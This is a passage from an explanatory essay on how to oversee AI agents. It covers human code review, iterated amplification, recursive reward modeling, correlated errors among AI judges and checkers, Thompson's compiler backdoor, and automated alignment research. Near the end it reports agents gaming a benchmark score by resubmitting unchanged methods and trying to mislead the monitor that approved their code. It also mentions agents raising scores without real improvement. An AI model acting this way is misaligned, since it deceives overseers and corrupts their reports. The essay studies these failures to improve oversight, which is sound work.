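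A more pessimistic view is that human approval becomes a formality. In He and colleagues' study, humans approved about half of the pull requests without comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports that most pull requests made by a person with AI ended without an explicit review, and that those from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster than those from core members. A missing comment or review doesn't prove that nobody read the code, and a good change may need no comment. A company could test its reviewers by planting a few known faults among the changes and counting how many they catch. If they catch almost none, the approval step does more harm than good, because others will rely on it.

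The remaining option is to slow the work to a pace at which people can check it. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training and held back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards. Anthropic would like frontier developers to have the option of slowing down together, but argues that a company that pauses alone mainly changes which company leads. That argument has less force inside a single company, because competition doesn't require every change to be merged as soon as an agent finishes it.

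Slowing everything down would lose most of the benefit of agents, since one person can follow only about six of them in the attention budget. Slowing down makes more sense where a mistake is hard to undo or could spread into later models, as with deletions, payments and the code that trains or monitors AI. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without a human reading them, and keep track of the code that people no longer review.

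## Using AI to check AI

When people no longer have time to review all of an AI system's work, another AI system can review it for them. Two papers from 2018, before today's agents existed, proposed using AI to help people supervise AI during training, so that supervision would improve along with the systems.

### Iterated amplification

A model learns from a training signal, such as correct answers to copy or scores for its attempts. For some tasks, nobody can supply one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. A person's quick opinion may be far from the best answer, and it takes about ten years to see how well a design works. Their method, iterated amplification, builds the signal out of easier questions:

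1. A person takes a hard question and asks an AI assistant several smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and which passengers it would serve badly.
2. The person combines the replies into an answer.
3. The assistant trains on many such questions and answers until it can give similar answers directly.
4. The person starts again with the better assistant, which can now handle harder sub-questions.

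At first the assistant answers at random, so it learns only what the person could work out alone. Its simple answers then let the person answer slightly harder questions, and the assistant learns to answer those too. If every question splits into three, after five levels, one answer from the assistant replaces answers to 3⁵ = 243 of the smallest questions. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines replies, and it produces most of the training data.

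The agent tree exists only during training, where recursion in operation produces the data for recursion in development. A person is still needed because no outside score defines a good answer. The assistant has to learn what counts as good from how the person weighs trade-offs, such as a cheaper transit system against a more reliable one.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The assistant learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of splitting and combining, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a fixed program did the splitting, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems this way.

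### Recursive reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes using AI to help people judge results. In ordinary reward modeling, people rate what an agent does, a separate model learns to predict their ratings, and those predictions serve as the agent's reward. Because this fails when people can't rate the work, in the recursive version each agent helps people rate the next one.

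To train an agent that writes novels, for instance, a user would have to read every draft. An agent trained earlier could help by summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and following how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs themselves, so they can judge an agent that does them.

The list of jobs has to be complete. If no job covers whether the ending makes sense, the novel-writing agent can earn full marks for a novel whose ending doesn't. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow from one agent to the next. If each agent preserved 95 percent of what the user cares about, a chain of ten would preserve about 60 percent.

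Together, the two methods assume that checking work is easier than doing it, that people can split a hard judgement into easier ones, and that the checkers don't share the faults of the systems they check.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Leike and colleagues support this assumption with an example from computer science. Suppose an agent has to find a round trip that visits each of 20 towns exactly once, using only existing roads. There are up to 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, possible trips. Some methods avoid trying them all, but the search can still take extremely long as the number of towns grows. A person can check a proposed trip by looking up only 20 roads.

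If an agent is asked whether a trip meeting certain conditions exists and it finds one, the trip itself proves the answer. If the agent reports that no such trip exists, there may be no short proof to check. Leike and colleagues accept that yes-or-no questions are an exception to the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it, and suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to judge than to produce. Code review has the same asymmetry. A reviewer can confirm a reported bug by running the program, but confirming that no bugs remain may take as much searching as finding one.

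*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, requires judgements that people get systematically wrong. One example is judging what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a model in use. Training agents on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. An agent's work could then pass review more and more often without becoming more reliable.

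### Whether hard judgements can be split

Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting a task among ten copies of an assistant can help train a better assistant, even if the copies together do only 10 percent better than one alone. Bowkis and colleagues agree that splitting helps if the parts of a task are easier to judge than the whole. But a part may still need expert judgement, and somebody has to combine the results.

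Suppose ten AI-written papers each find evidence that a new model isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. A reader starts at even odds and thinks each result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds that it isn't scheming rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, leaving a risk of about 0.1 percent. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, in which case the odds are about 2 to 1 and the risk is about 33 percent.

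Even if every paper is sound within its stated limits, the conclusion drawn from all of them together can be badly wrong. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be worse when AI does the research, because agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions. Methods such as iterated amplification don't yet have a good way to combine evidence of this kind.

### A fault in the tool that looks for faults

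Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an extreme case of a shared fault in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles a login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code could find this change, so the attacker adds a second one that makes the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes whenever it compiles that source. The attacker builds this compiler once, then deletes both changes from the source. The source is now clean, but every compiler built from it with the altered compiler still contains both changes.

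GCC compiles itself in three stages and checks that the last two results match. This wouldn't reveal a fault hidden in the compiler, because both results would contain it. An engineer can reveal the fault by compiling the clean source with an unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile the source again. Under controlled conditions, the final program should be identical to the original compiler, and a difference is a reason to investigate. The test won't detect a fault that both compilers hide.

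AI models can pass on faults even without an attacker. One model may write its successor's training data, grade its answers and review the code that trains it, so a single blind spot can affect all three. An unrelated model can check the work here too, but two good models can answer the same question differently, so a mismatch is much weaker evidence of a fault. Models from different companies are also less independent than they look.

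### How often models share mistakes

Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10 percent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, 1 percent of faults get past both. If the second checker misses four in five of the faults that the first missed, 8 percent get past both, or 80 out of 1,000 instead of 10. Testing each checker separately would not reveal the difference, because each would still miss 10 percent.

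*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a checker accepts the errors that the agent actually makes:

chance of accepting a wrong result = chance the result is wrong × chance the checker accepts it if it is wrong

A checker's overall accuracy can hide its failure to catch errors. If an agent is right 90 percent of the time, a checker that approves everything is also right 90 percent of the time, even though it catches none of the agent's errors.

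*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random choice would give 33 percent. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Errors like these distort the scores that models give one another, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging marks the wrong answer as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had models mark answers without an answer key. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model did better on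 a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41 percent. Across all the judges, models that were more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, even after adjusting for accuracy.

Newer models show the same problems. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judged one another's answers to medical questions and handling of simulated patients. The judges tended to rank their own model's responses higher than outside judges did, and a grading rubric didn't remove the bias.

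Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how much a panel of judges adds. The judges had to choose the better of two responses, and the table shows results for 400 pairs with known answers. To estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth, the study uses

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ = 0, each judge counts fully, and if ρ = 1, the whole panel counts as one.

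| Panel | Judges | Worth in independent judges | Average accuracy | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

A majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 barely beat a single judge. If their errors were independent, the vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time. The models made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of 8 percent, when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60 percent of the time. That is less than the four in five in the example, but far more than the 8 percent that independent errors would give.

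Adding the five small models to the six large ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges and slightly improved its vote. The panel of three did better still, so checkers need to be good as well as different. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly finds that nine AI judges provide about two independent votes, and that adding judges beyond five brings almost no benefit.

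How much the models' errors overlap depends on the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check whether agents' work met a list of requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. Two models that err in opposite directions can usefully check each other, but someone has to settle their disagreements.

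In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this more directly with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 64 of the errors. One such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 85, but still missed 43 percent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. The study is also weak evidence because Song had no raw output from the same-model reviews.

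A second model is therefore worth having, but nobody should multiply the two error rates as if the models were independent.

### A reviewer and a team of researchers

AI can catch bugs that people miss. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Engineers had already missed all of these bugs, so the test measures what the reviewer adds to their checks. If people miss 10 percent of bugs and the reviewer catches a third of those, about 6.7 percent get through.

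Anthropic ran the test itself and doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises. The company presents the result as Claude catching its engineers' mistakes. Claude now writes most of the code, so the reviewer increasingly checks the work of a model like itself and may catch a smaller share of the faults.

Agents can also look for ways to correct a model's behavior. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and shared the results.

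The study measured how much of the gap to a perfect result each method closed on three to five benchmarks. It combined these shares into a score with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes half the gap on each of two benchmarks scores 0.5, while one that closes 90 percent on the first and nothing on the second scores zero. This discourages agents from fixing only the easy problems.

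On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These are good results for a search that optimizes a score, since the self-editing agents described earlier sometimes raised their score without improving what it measured.

The comparison with people is much less convincing. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for each and covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the AI result is the best of about 150 attempts, while people submitted only about four ideas per failure and couldn't see their scores and try again. The score also falls to zero if one benchmark doesn't improve, which puts first attempts at a severe disadvantage. On three failures,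 no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also found that agents did no better when given a human idea to start from. This suggests that people's ideas added little on these tasks, though people still chose the failures and the benchmarks.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. This is the closest real example of the 2018 proposals, in which one model helps align a more capable one. But the audit covers only the same ten failures, so it doesn't show that the two versions are almost equally safe overall.

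The study flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4 percent, for cheating. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. The true number may be higher, because the monitor and the final reviewer of suspected cheating were also Claude Opus 4.8. The hidden benchmark is a stronger safeguard because the operating system blocked the agents from accessing its data, regardless of what a monitor noticed.

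### Where a chain of checkers can stop

When one model checks another, someone also has to measure how good the checker is. *Pramana* (2026) describes the resulting regress. Measuring an AI judge requires correct answers, and if a stronger judge supplies them, that judge has to be measured too. Adding checkers doesn't solve this, because even a chain of a hundred models will miss 5 percent of faults if every available model misses those same faults. The chain has to end in something that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

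People can check a small sample of the results, though not all of them. If an agent gets 10 percent of its tasks wrong and experts check 500 results without seeing the AI checker's verdicts, they should find about 50 wrong ones. If the AI checker accepted 40 of those, it lets through about 80 percent of the agent's errors, with a margin of roughly 11 points either way. The company then knows that the checker catches few of this agent's errors, even if its overall accuracy is high. The sample can't reveal errors that the experts also miss. People also have to set the goal, since no chain of models can determine how much a city should pay for a more reliable bus.

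A formal proof can remove human and AI judgement from part of the check. An agent may search for a proof by any method, and a small ordinary program then verifies every step. The program doesn't share the model's blind spots, but it verifies only the statement it is given. A proof could show that the web shop's delivery fee is never negative, but the shop might still charge five cents instead of five dollars. As with the Gödel machine, nobody knows how to write down and prove the most important statement, that a large model will behave well in every situation.

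A real-world test doesn't need such a statement. The shop's accounts will show the missing delivery money even if every model and reviewer approved the code. Science also corrects itself this way. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physicists long believed light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give up the idea. But a real-world test reveals a mistake only after the mistake has had its effect. That is acceptable for a delivery fee the shop can correct the next day, but much less so for the safety of a powerful new model, because people might learn that the checkers were wrong only when the model causes a disaster.

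Bowkis and colleagues suggest practicing on finished research too recent to have been in a model's training data. Because the answers are known, people can measure the errors of agents and their checkers before relying on them for unanswered questions.
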